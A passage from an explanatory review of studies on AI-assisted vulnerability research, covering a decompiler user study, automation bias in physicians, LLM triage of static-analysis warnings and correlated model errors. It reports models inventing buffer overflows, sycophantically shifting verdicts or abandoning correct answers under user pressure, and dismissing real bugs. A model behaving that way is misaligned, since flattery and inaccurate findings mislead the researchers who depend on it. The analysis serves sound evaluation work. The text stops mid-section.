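Compiling a program usually removes its comments, the names of its functions and variables, and many of its types. Reverse engineers put back what they can as they read. With the model, experts ended a session with 84 such additions on average, compared with 54 without it, and novices with 67, compared with 41.

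The extra names, types and comments were not associated with better understanding. People who wrote more of them themselves tended to score higher, but the number the model wrote showed no significant relationship with the score. Basque and colleagues propose that naming a function makes a reader commit to a hypothesis about it, and that a reader who lets the model name it skips this step. Better understanding could also be the cause, since people who understand a program have more to write down.

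In the most useful pattern, participants asked the model for a summary of a function and then renamed the function themselves. This happened 154 times and tended to go with a higher understanding rate. Having the model rename a function's variables before naming the function themselves also went with a higher rate, but happened only 19 times. Both fit the older working habit of treating a familiar pattern as a clue and then forming one's own guess, although here too, better analysts may simply have been more likely to work this way.

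Poor names don't fully explain why the model's additions failed to help. On the 13 functions that implement known algorithms, the model's names were right 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people who named the functions themselves. On another 37 functions, the model's names were right 57% of the time and people's names 65%, a difference that was not significant.

*A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between what readers liked and what helped them. Forty students and professionals answered questions about four short functions. Some versions had variable and type names from DIRTY, a machine-learning tool older than today's assistants. In one function, DIRTY used the name `index` where the original source had `klen`, the length of a key. DIRTY's names improved performance little or not at all, but participants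 preferred the code that had them.

### Asking on the first visit

Basque and colleagues also compared the ten participants with the highest understanding rates on their model-assisted program with the ten with the lowest. The top ten were split evenly between experts and novices, but the bottom ten included only one expert. Expertise thus seems to have protected people from the worst results, though experts were also faster without a model.

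The two groups made similar numbers of queries, averaging 29 for the top ten and 37 for the bottom ten, but distributed them differently across functions. The top ten averaged 1.71 queries per function, compared with 3.43 for the bottom ten. On functions longer than the median of 31 lines, the top ten made queries roughly half as often as the bottom ten.

Nine of the top ten participants made all their queries about a function during their first visit to it, for most of the functions they examined. Participants who worked this way had an average rate of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for everyone using the model. The paper's text gives the number of such participants as 11, but one of its charts shows 14, so either two or five of them finished outside the top ten.

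This is weak support for a rule such as "ask once and move on". A reader who understands a function after one summary has no reason to ask again, while a reader who is lost may ask several times. The measure also divides by time, so anyone who moves quickly through the program gets a higher rate for the same score. The experiment did not assign people to either way of working, so it can't show that asking early improved anyone's performance.

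In this experiment, people who often used language models for reverse engineering understood the programs no better than the others did. They made fewer queries, about 20 compared with 35, which may mean they were more cautious.

### Three buffer overflows that did not exist

Three participants described a nonexistent buffer overflow in RPC. All three had used the vulnerability command, and the model had suggested the overflow to each of them in a different function. They spent at least 231% more time on those functions than average.

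The lost time was probably short, because the functions are small. Participants spent about two and a half minutes on an average function, and 231% more than that is a little over eight minutes. The functions in question may have taken longer than average anyway. The false lead probably did more harm to the rest of the analysis, because according to the conference slides all three people went on to submit an incorrect solution early. Stopping early also raises the understanding rate for a given score, so the study's main measure may understate the harm.

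The slides report three detected hallucinations in 1,517 responses, or less than 1%. This understates the model's error rate because it leaves out hallucinations that readers rejected. One expert wrote afterwards that the model had reported a use-after-free that was not there. Most of the 1,517 queries asked for names and summaries, and only 34 used the vulnerability command. The three hallucinations, all false overflows, amount to 9% of those 34 uses, which still counts only the ones that people believed.

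A much higher figure appears in a December 2025 blog post from EURECOM, a French research institute where one of the researchers works. According to the post, participants pursued false hypotheses introduced by the model in about 20% of sessions. The paper does not support this. It counts 20 write-ups out of 96 with at least one misunderstanding of any kind, from any source. Ten came from people using the model and ten from people working without it:

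| | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Write-ups | 48 | 48 |
| With any misunderstanding | 10 (21%) | 10 (21%) |
| With an invented flaw suggested by the model | 3 (6%) | Not possible |

The even split means that people misread code about as often without a model as with one. The model could still have affected the number of misunderstandings, because with 48 write-ups in each group, the true rates could differ by around 16 percentage points in either direction. The model may also have prevented some mistakes while causing others.

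The same blog post states that experts "frequently followed the lead" when the model suggested a vulnerability that did not exist. This claim also goes beyond the published evidence, because the paper documents only three people who did so and does not say whether any of them was an expert. The paper's introduction mentions that hallucinated vulnerabilities harmed some experts, but an expert could have lost time on a false lead without including it in the write-up. Basque and colleagues withhold individual results, even on request, to protect participants' privacy, so outsiders can't check the claim.

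At most three of the 24 experts reported an invented overflow, and possibly none did. The paper also does not give the number of experts who received a false suggestion and rejected it, so nobody can calculate how often expertise protected those who received one.

Participants who used the vulnerability command more tended to score lower. The correlation was −0.35, which is large by the paper's threshold of 0.2. Squaring it gives about 0.12, so the number of vulnerability queries accounts for roughly an eighth of the variation in scores.

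False suggestions may explain the correlation, since they led people astray in the three known cases. But someone who has read for an hour without finding the flaw is also more likely to ask the model to find it, and would probably score badly whatever the answer. With only 34 queries among 48 people, a handful of struggling participants could produce much of the correlation. This experiment gave everyone the same menu of commands, whereas one that gave the command to a random subset of participants could separate the two explanations.

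### What participants thought had helped

After the experiment, 44 of the 48 participants agreed that the model had helped them understand functions faster, and 34 agreed that it had made them more confident in their solution. Yet their write-ups contained misunderstandings just as often with the model as without it. The paper doesn't break down the participants' answers by expertise, but it separately concludes that experts overestimated some of the features.

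Participants' opinions clearly matched the measured results for only two features. They found summaries useful and distrusted the vulnerability command. Their praise for variable renaming had some support, because renaming variables was associated with a higher understanding rate when people then named the function themselves. They also praised library call explanations and automatic function renaming, but Basque and colleagues found no such association for either. One expert said the library call explanations had sped up the work, although experts as a group were no faster.

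The experts may have been partly right. A feature can save effort on one function without changing the result for a whole program, and the experts did spend less time on the four standard algorithms. The study did not test each feature separately, so it can't show that the library explanations were useless. But the study gives good reason not to accept an expert's report that a tool helped as evidence that it did.

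One expert in the experiment admitted to hurrying and "relying a bit too much on the LLM support", and to missing important details as a result. Another did not want novices to use the model at all, fearing they would analyse many programs without understanding them, but novices were the group whose understanding rate improved.

EURECOM's post compares these findings with a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced open-source developers worked 19% slower when they could use AI tools. The resemblance is limited, because the experts in Basque and colleagues' study were not slower overall, and their largest slowdown was on two functions.

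### Limits of the experiment

The models belong to the GPT-4o generation, and newer agents working alone have since matched the ten best participants on the same two programs. Participants also consulted the models in a way that is now outdated, through a menu command that sent one function at a time. The model therefore could not look up the callers that might have ruled out an overflow. An agent that can search the whole program should make fewer such mistakes, so the three false overflows are weak evidence of how often a model of late 2026 would report one.

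The ban on running the programs affects the result more directly. Normally, a researcher who suspects an overflow can send the program a long input and see what happens, but these participants could only keep reading. The experiment may therefore overstate the harm a false suggestion does when testing is easy. Its conditions are closer to those of a researcher who has firmware but no device to run it on, or who accepts a model's answer without testing it.

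The programs were small and not deliberately obfuscated. It is unclear how realistic participants found them. In the text of the paper, 39 of 48 participants (81%) agreed that the programs were good examples of real-world software, but a table in the appendix shows 31 (65%). Participants also knew that each program contained a route to the protected file. A researcher auditing real software has no such assurance, and might pursue a false lead for longer or abandon a true one sooner.

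Experts' work with models has also changed. In Hex-Rays' *LLMs Have Reshaped How We Think About Decompilation and Collaboration*, a July 2026 post, Basque describes arriving at a qualifying round for the hacking contest at DEF CON, a security conference, and finding that none of the team had a decompiler open. They had all given the programs to Codex agents and spent most of their time suggesting approaches, improving the agents' tools and rejecting proofs of concept that did not work. An expert in that position judges the results of the agents' analysis, often without having read the code first. Basque and colleagues' participants read the code themselves, so the experiment did not test how well experts do this newer job.

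## Automation bias, anchoring and sycophancy among experts

An expert who judges an agent's findings without first reading the code starts from the agent's hypothesis. The best experiments on how wrong advice affects experts in that position come from medicine, because security has few.

### How each effect would work in an audit

Anchoring on a function that a model flags can do harm even if the researcher doesn't believe the model's claim. Suppose a researcher has ten hours to audit an image parser with 40 functions, or 15 minutes for each. A model reports that one of them, `read_palette`, uses memory after releasing it. The researcher spends four hours on that function and its callers, which leaves about nine minutes for each of the other 39. If the real flaw is in `free_frame`, the researcher is now less likely to find it, even after rejecting the model's claim.

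The report also explains the flaw in five steps with line numbers. Without the report, a researcher would start where the input enters and follow each branch. With it open, it is quicker to look up the five lines and confirm that each does what the report says. All five may match, but an `if` statement that the report omits, between the third and fourth lines, may make the function return early. A researcher who checks only the cited lines will miss that statement, so automation bias can persist even after a check that feels thorough.

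Sycophancy matters when the researcher already has a hunch and asks, "isn't this a use-after-free?" The value of a "yes" depends on how often the model would also agree with a mistaken hunch. If a model agreed with 90% of correct hunches and 75% of mistaken ones, its agreement would multiply the odds of a flaw by only 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2, and a researcher who was 50% sure should become about 55% sure. If it agreed with every hunch, its agreement shouldn't change the researcher's confidence at all.

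### Doctors given wrong advice

In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. They distinguished complacency, the tendency to rely on automated advice, from bias, the tendency to adopt it without independent verification. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed both to how people allocate attention. If that is right, knowledge alone offers limited protection, because an expert with 45 findings to review has little attention for each.

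Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists in 2023. The radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting them. They believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the readers rated correctly:

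| Readers | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the loss in accuracy from about 60 percentage points to 37, but very experienced radiologists still misjudged more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the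 others. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

That average includes the three cases with correct advice. If the faulty advice caused the entire drop, the loss on the cases with faulty advice was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the advice may be larger still.

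Both experiments compare wrong advice with correct advice, so they don't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, 46 physicians in dermatology answered each of 16 questions alone before seeing an answer from an assistant built on Llama-4 Scout, along with the sources it cited. They could then change their answers. Overall, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

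In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought none of the citations supported the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought at least one did. These counts are small, and the convincing citations were not assigned at random, so a physician who already found the wrong answer persuasive may have been readier to see support for it. Even so, the result is a warning about vulnerability reports that cite files and line numbers, as the invented SQLite entries did.

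*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

Experts appear less easily misled when the rate is calculated over all assessments, including those where the AI was right. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts dropped a correct judgement for a wrong AI suggestion in 38 of all 560 assessments, or about 7%. The same calculation for Chanda and colleagues' data gives 17 of 736, or about 2%, but physicians gave way in 17 of the 48 cases where they could have been misled, or about 35%. Time pressure in the pathology experiment didn't make such reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

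*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes another trial, which tested a chatbot with real patients. Physicians' notes with and without the chatbot's help were nearly indistinguishable, which is evidence against wholesale copying of its output. The trial analysed ordinary notes rather than responses to planted errors, so it provides little evidence of how the physicians would have handled a wrong answer.

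### What carries over to code

A radiologist has no quick way to test a suggested rating, whereas a security researcher can often compile the program and try the input. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, cite an experiment in which explanations reduced overreliance when checking the answer was easier than doing the whole task alone. The medical figures therefore probably overstate the risk of overreliance when a claimed buffer overflow comes with a short reproducer.

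They are a better guide to claims that a researcher can't test by running code, such as whether a live system's settings block an attack, whether two threads can collide in a rare order, or whether a project's threat model covers the result. A successful run can even mislead, because someone who watches a program crash has good evidence of a bug and may feel equally sure of the security label attached to it. The 45 claims that OSS-Scanner sent to curl came with reproducers, but 40 were still wrong about security.

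Vulnerability researchers may also see errors less often than participants in the medical experiments did. Those experiments planted errors in 30% to 50% of the later or treated cases, while reviewers in Project Glasswing rejected about 9% of the serious flaws they assessed. Rarer errors might be harder to catch if people stop looking for them. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions for a similar reason, but they gave the same ten to everyone, so their experiment can't measure the effect of starting that way. It is still unclear whether experts check less as a model improves.

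Vulnerability researchers also have different motives from physicians in an experiment, who gain nothing if the suggested diagnosis is true. A confirmed vulnerability can bring a researcher credit and sometimes money, so researchers could be more tempted to believe a false claim of a flaw than the medical results suggest.

### The evidence from security

The closest security equivalent of the medical trials is a 2025 experiment by Serafini and colleagues, who gave 76 participants a manipulated version of ChatGPT that recommended MD5, an outdated hash function with known weaknesses. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither warnings nor changes to the prompt overcame the participants' overreliance. The experiment is good evidence that people follow wrong security advice, but it studied developers choosing what to write. Vulnerability researchers might be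 more suspicious because they are looking for mistakes.

Other experiments on writing code found different levels of harm. Biolo and colleagues describe one by Perry and colleagues, in which developers using an early OpenAI model wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated it as more secure. In a second experiment, Sandoval and colleagues found only marginal differences on a single task in C. Both experiments tested models that are now very old.

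Biolo and colleagues' study of patching has no main results yet, only a published protocol and a pilot with eight PhD students, who submitted 16 patches with GPT-4o-mini and 16 without. Eight of the assisted patches and seven of the unassisted ones passed all the tests. Two patches worked normally but left a security hole, and both were written without the model. The pilot is far too small to support any conclusions, and the planned study of 60 freelance developers is meant to test whether models encourage such false fixes. Participants in the pilot reported trusting the model's output with little verification.

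*LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025) describes two focus groups of master's students, one with 11 students working without a model and one with 10 using one. The tasks resembled a certification exam, with questions about phishing, passwords and suspicious logins. The group with a model did better on most tasks. The largest gap was on a legitimate message, which 88% of the assisted group recognised as harmless, compared with 18% of the other group. On one of the hardest questions, several assisted students chose the wrong defence.

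Pekaric and colleagues warn about automation bias more strongly than their evidence supports. They did not plant wrong advice, so they couldn't measure how often participants accepted it. They also compared two small groups that differed in age, and did not report assigning people at random. The study is weak evidence that a model helps students with routine questions, and it provides almost no evidence about experts reading C code.

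*Tool-Assisted CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* (2026) reports a survey of 389 people from online platforms who rated the severity of vulnerabilities, some with a tool that highlighted relevant words in the description. The tool could make users more confident, but it improved accuracy only for some kinds of flaw. Because it did not explain code, the result is only loosely relevant to language models.

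None of these studies gave experienced vulnerability researchers a planted false explanation. The reverse engineering study came closest. Three people in it believed in an overflow that did not exist, but the study's false claims arose by accident. The medical trials are therefore the best available evidence of how badly an expert can be misled, though the size of the effect in code is very uncertain.

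### How far a stated belief moves a model

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, measured how eight models respond to an earlier verdict on the code. Their main test used 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and the repaired version of each. The models saw the same code with a statement that an automated analysis had marked it safe or vulnerable.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 28 percentage points more of the real flaws with the "vulnerable" label than with the "safe" label, but it also raised false alarms on 32 points more of the repaired functions. GPT-5.2 found 9 points fewer flaws with the "vulnerable" label and raised 11 points fewer false alarms. Across all models and three programming languages, the share of flaws found changed by an average of 23.5% relative to each model's normal rate. Changing how the prompt described the purpose of the review had a larger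 effect of 33.2%.

The labels changed how willing the models were to report a flaw without making them better at recognising one. Precision, the share of "vulnerable" verdicts that were correct, stayed between 0.49 and 0.55. Since half the functions were vulnerable, precision *p* corresponds to a ratio of

P(verdict | flaw) / P(verdict | no flaw) = *p* / (1 − *p*),

which here is between 0.96 and 1.22. A researcher who was 50% sure of a flaw should have been at most 55% sure after one of these models agreed. The models saw single functions and had ten words to explain themselves, so an agent with the whole project could do better.

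A model could also switch to the correct verdict for the wrong reason. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 flagged a vulnerable function only after the researchers changed what they said about its author, and it identified the real flaw in only two of them.

Specific claims can have a different effect from bare verdicts. Liu and Gao gave 11 model configurations notes about particular operations in C and C++ functions, some true and some false. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances that a check existed lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 points. False alarms that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy. They raised one DeepSeek model's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, because the model looked for the check and found it. A false alarm can therefore prompt a useful search, at least if the code that refutes it is in the same function.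 The notes were presented as coming from an analysis tool, and a model might treat a user's opinion differently.

Users can also pressure a model by pushing back after it answers. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested 11 models on moral questions, comparing each reply with one given without pressure. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, some of the models changed their answers under pressure.

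| Model | User fairly confidently states the opposite view | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

A user's stated opinion hardly changed Claude Opus 5's answers, so a researcher can't assume that all current models defer to the user. The models that did defer were much more easily swayed when they were uncertain. On the ten questions where Sonnet 5's own answers were most divided, the user's opinion shifted them by 91.7 points. In an audit, the model may well be least sure about the code on which a researcher most wants a second opinion.

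On the moral questions, Huang and Zhang measured whether a model changed its verdict, not whether the verdict was right. In arithmetic tests, which had known answers, one model recalculated under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. When challenged, two small models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) gave up about 42% of their correct answers but corrected only 12 to 14% of their wrong ones. Repeating "are you sure?" until the answer changes would therefore do more harm than good with those models.

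False premises can also mislead stronger models and affect tasks closer to code. In *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning*, GPT-5.2 on a high reasoning setting went along with 36% of deliberately contradictory problems. In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026), biased prompts changed up to 72% of verdicts about code smells, which are signs of poor design. These studies did not measure long security conversations, where a researcher may repeat the same suspicion many times. Checkmarx falsely told the model that an attack had failed, and the model came up with an explanation. This shows that a model can accept a false premise in a security conversation, but not how often it happens.

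### When help feels greater than it is

Researchers may not notice when a model is misleading them. METR's 2025 trial suggests that experts can misjudge how much a tool helps them, even on their own work. Sixteen experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

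That slowdown was measured with AI tools from early 2025. METR (2026) began another experiment in August 2025 but considers its results unreliable, mainly because more developers declined to take part if they had to work without AI. Developers who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to decline, so the remaining data would understate the speedup. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) nevertheless suggests that newer models meaningfully speed up developers.

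The later data also make developers' expectations look less misguided. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. The original trial remains good evidence that people can feel helped when they aren't, but not that today's tools slow experts down. It also measured time, so it can't show how often the developers believed a false explanation.

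### Dismissing true findings

Warnings about overreliance can lead readers to rely too little on AI, an error human-factors researchers call *disuse*. Liu and Gao note that false alarms often cause it. A maintainer who has read 20 reports of nonexistent flaws may close the next report after a paragraph, even if it describes a real flaw.

In the dermatology study, undue distrust caused more errors than overreliance. Physicians rejected the assistant's correct answer in 61 of the 171 decisions where they were initially wrong and it was right. They switched to its wrong answer in only 17 of the 48 where they were initially right and it was wrong. By the study's counts, the assistant was right in about 87.5% of all decisions, so a physician who accepted every answer would have beaten the 82.6% that physicians averaged with its help.

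People may also distrust advice simply because it comes from a machine. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) gave 57 master's students eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Center and varied whether the final recommendation appeared to come from a human expert or an AI. Students disagreed more with recommendations attributed to the AI, although they perceived the two sources as equally biased. Those with more security expertise were more inclined to agree with the recommendations. This is reasonable evidence of distrust among students, but weak evidence about professionals who have dealt with hundreds of machine-written reports.

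Labeling advice as human or AI doesn't always change how it affects experts. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice made physicians less accurate under either label.

For vulnerability reports, distrust can outlast the reasons for it. In the first half of 2025, each real vulnerability reported to curl cost the team 30 to 240 person-hours of assessment. With the confirmed share back at about 15% from March 2026, the same time per report gives a cost of

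1.5 / 0.15 = 10 to 12 / 0.15 = 80 person-hours.

A maintainer who still judged reports by the 2025 rate would overestimate the work involved threefold. Maintainers may be slow to correct this through experience, because they soon learn when a report they investigated was false, but if they dismiss a true one, they may not find out until someone else finds the flaw.

The right amount of trust also differs between claims in the same report. Most of the security labels in curl's November batch were wrong, but an expert who discarded the reports for that reason would have missed 41 real problems.

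## When the model says there is no bug

Experts and models both sometimes dismiss true findings. Somebody has to read a false alarm before acting on it and may then notice the mistake, but a false "no bug here" produces no report, so nobody has a reason to look again.

### One run against every run

One working reproducer can confirm a flaw, but a claim that code is safe must hold for every input, path, and build that people use. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs, and overlooking one of them can make the claim false.

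Most code has no serious flaw, so a model's "no bug" answers can usually be right even if it is poor at recognising flaws. The useful measure is how far the answer should lower the odds of a flaw:

P("no bug" | flaw) / P("no bug" | no flaw).

In the Carnegie Mellon test of 64 function pairs, GPT-5.5 reported no bug in about 31% of the flawed functions and 51% of the patched ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.31 / 0.51 ≈ 0.61, so a researcher who started at even odds should still put the chance of a flaw at about 38% after that report. A single run can be even weaker evidence. On code with a known flaw, o3 reported no bug in 66 of Heelan's 100 runs.

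Liu and Gao found that models disputed false alarms in their answers far more often than false assurances. In a preliminary test on 30 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, DeepSeek's chat model judged 10 pairs correctly when it reasoned step by step. When it worked through a checklist of safety conditions, it got only five or six right, because it called more functions safe after completing the list. The test was small, but it is a reason not to trust an explanation just because it is thorough.

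### A limit that a negative number passes

Li and colleagues give an example from an Android audio driver, simplified here. An attacker controls `value`.

```c
int items[16];
if (value > 16)
    return -EINVAL;
int n = value;
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = next_value();
```

The check appears to keep the loop inside the array. But `value` is a 64-bit `long`, which the reader can only learn from a definition elsewhere in the kernel. Suppose the attacker sends −(2<sup>32</sup> − 17), or −4,294,967,279:

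1. The number is negative, so it passes the check.
2. Storing it in `n`, a 32-bit `int`, keeps only the low 32 bits, which gives 17.
3. The loop runs up to `i = 16` and writes to `items[16]`, one place past the end of the array.

A language-model filter and a human reviewer had both dismissed the warning about this code, although the vendor had patched the flaw.

### How Evident divides the work

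Li and colleagues argue that a model's explanation alone cannot justify dismissing a warning. Some static analysers can prove that no run reaches the error by considering all possible values together, but doing so precisely for the whole Linux kernel takes too much computing power. Their system, Evident, has a model prepare a small part of the kernel for analysis and leaves the verdict to the analyser:

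1. A fast detector issues a warning that identifies where untrusted data enters, which operation it may break, and the route between them.
2. The model writes a *harness*, here a small C program that sets up the objects the driver expects and calls the relevant code. The model can look up definitions in the kernel source.
3. The model decides where the untrusted numbers go but not what range they have. Evident lets each number take every value its C type allows. In the audio example, a model might have assumed a sensible range of 0 to 16, which would have hidden the bug.
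4. Evident checks that the harness has not narrowed those inputs, that the analysis reaches the suspect operation, and that it does not skip part of the reported route. If a check fails, the model gets the diagnosis and tries again.
5. Frama-C/Eva, a static analyser for C, examines the harness. Evident dismisses the warning only if Eva shows that the error cannot occur there. If Eva runs out of time or can't decide, the warning stays for a person to read.

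The researchers tested Evident on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, of which 40 were real bugs. They compared it with OpenAI's Codex and with BugLens, an earlier system that Li, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel*. All the systems in this table used GPT-5.5, but only Evident left the decision to an analyser.

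| System | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Evident | 102 | 0 |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| Codex | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 |

Evident also kept every real bug with three other models, while dismissing between 78 and 98 false alarms.

Evident has the lowest overall accuracy in the table, at 71% compared with 76.5% for BugLens, but accuracy treats a lost bug and an unnecessary review as equally bad. Evident leaves 25 more false alarms than BugLens and keeps 14 more real bugs. If each false alarm takes half an hour to read, the extra work is 12.5 hours, or less than an hour for each additional bug kept.

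In the most informative comparison, GPT-5.5 received Evident's harnesses and Eva's results and made the final decision. It dismissed four real bugs, three because it reasoned wrongly about C integers, and it dismissed slightly fewer false alarms than Evident had. In another variant, the model chose the input ranges itself and no checks followed, and Evident lost nine real bugs, eight because the ranges were too narrow.

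Even with none of 40 bugs lost, the true loss rate could be up to about 7%. The uncertainty is probably greater than that figure implies, because 39 of the 40 came from one detector and two groups of drivers. Eva's proof also applies to the harness, not to the kernel. The checks catch common ways a harness can hide a bug, but they can't guarantee that it preserves every dangerous run. Evident also only assesses warnings that a detector has already raised, so its results don't show whether the rest of the code is safe.

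### Systems that let the model decide

Other systems try to improve the model's judgement. BugLens asks the model to collect the checks on a value and work out what each one guarantees. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) gives the model the analyser's path through the code and guidance on the suspected type of flaw. *Towards Effective Complementary Security Analysis using Large Language Models* (Wagner, Müller and colleagues, 2025) has the model score each warning from 0 to 10 and dismiss those below a threshold. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tests agents that can search the project.

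Vulnhalla, a tool from the security company CyberArk, asks a language model guided questions about possible bugs. *Vulnhalla* (Kosman, 2025) gives the example of a short C program that copies text between two 17-byte buffers. The program reads at most 16 characters plus a final zero byte, so the copy always fits. The static analyser CodeQL still issued a warning because the copy length came from the source buffer. ChatGPT-5.1 agreed with the warning even when it had the whole program. It reached the correct verdict after the prompt made it first answer four groups of questions about where the buffers get their sizes and whether these change, where their values come from, what checks apply, and what else happens to the variables.

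The table shows what these systems dismissed. Some of the counts for Xiong and Zhang follow from their percentages.

| System and model | Test | False alarms dismissed | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BugLens, o3-mini | Linux kernel drivers | 218 of 227 | 0 of 24 |
| ZeroFalse, GPT-5 | Seven real projects | Nearly all | About 9% |
| Vulnhalla | 100 C repositories | Not measured | Not measured |
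| Wagner and colleagues, GPT-4o | Java benchmark | 80 of 128 (62.5%) | 0 of 275 |
| Wagner and colleagues, Phi-4 | One real project | 22 of 65 (33.85%) | 0 of 49 |
| Xiong and Zhang, OpenHands with GPT-5 | Real Java projects | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| Xiong and Zhang, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | Five C and C++ projects | 21 of 22 | 1 of 28 |

Vulnhalla has the largest gap in its evidence. Kosman's results by warning type add up to 2,652 CodeQL alerts, of which the model kept 442. Of those, 144 were real problems. Kosman calls the drop a reduction in false positives, which assumes that all 2,210 dismissed alerts were false. If 1% were real, the model discarded about 22 real problems. If someone read a random sample of 300 dismissed alerts and found no real problems, they could be 95% confident that less than about 1% of all the dismissed alerts were real. At Kosman's estimate of three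 minutes per alert, that would take 15 hours.

The missing figure matters less to someone looking for a flaw to report. Kosman used Vulnhalla to find flaws in the Linux kernel, FFmpeg, Redis and other projects in two days for under $80. But a maintainer who closed the 2,210 alerts based on the model's output would be relying on an error rate that nobody has measured.

The zeros in the table are also weaker evidence than they look, because Wagner and colleagues used the correct answers to choose each threshold, picking one that lost no real flaws where they could. A team with a new project doesn't have those answers. GPT-4o lost no real flaws on the benchmark but lost one on the real project at its best threshold. Phi-4's result on that project is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 6%.

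The BugLens result depended on the model and the prompt. In a test with 22 real bugs, o3-mini missed none when the researchers took the majority of several answers, but five other models missed between one and 13. o3-mini missed 18 when a simple prompt asked whether the warning was a bug. In the later Evident study, BugLens missed between four and 17 of 40 bugs, depending on the model. That study isn't a direct repeat because it used newer models, somewhat different labels, and a version of BugLens that did not assess security impact.

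Wrong labels can also hide a model's errors. If a human reviewer wrongly dismisses a warning and a model agrees, the test counts the model's answer as correct. BugLens exposed four real bugs that reviewers had previously dismissed, and Evident then recovered the audio bug that both a reviewer and a model had missed. Published counts of missed flaws may therefore be too low.

An agent can filter out most false alarms by dismissing almost every alert. Xiong and Zhang report in their abstract that agents identified up to 93.3% of false alarms on real Java projects. OpenHands with GPT-5 achieved that figure, but it also dismissed two-thirds of the real flaws. Different definitions may partly explain those dismissals, since the researchers called an alert real if it matched the analyser's description, while GPT-5 may have judged alerts by whether an attacker could exploit them. With Claude Sonnet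 4, OpenHands dismissed only two of 19 real flaws, but also only 21 of 31 false alarms.

### Asking a second model

Suppose two reviewers each wrongly clear 20% of real flaws. If their errors are independent, both clear 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%. If they always make the same errors, both clear 20% and the second review adds nothing. In between, when each reviewer wrongly clears a share *q* of the flaws and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share that both clear is

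*q*<sup>2</sup> + *ρq*(1 − *q*).

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for models choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If vulnerability reviewers were equally correlated, the two in the example would both clear a real flaw about 13% of the time. For pairs of a frontier model and a small open-weight model, the correlation was only 0.07, which would lower that figure to about 5%. But the open-weight models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so one reviewer in such a pair would be much weaker.

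The benefit also depends on who can dismiss a finding. Often, a second model tries to refute the first one's findings, and a flaw survives only if both accept it. The same two reviewers then lose far more:

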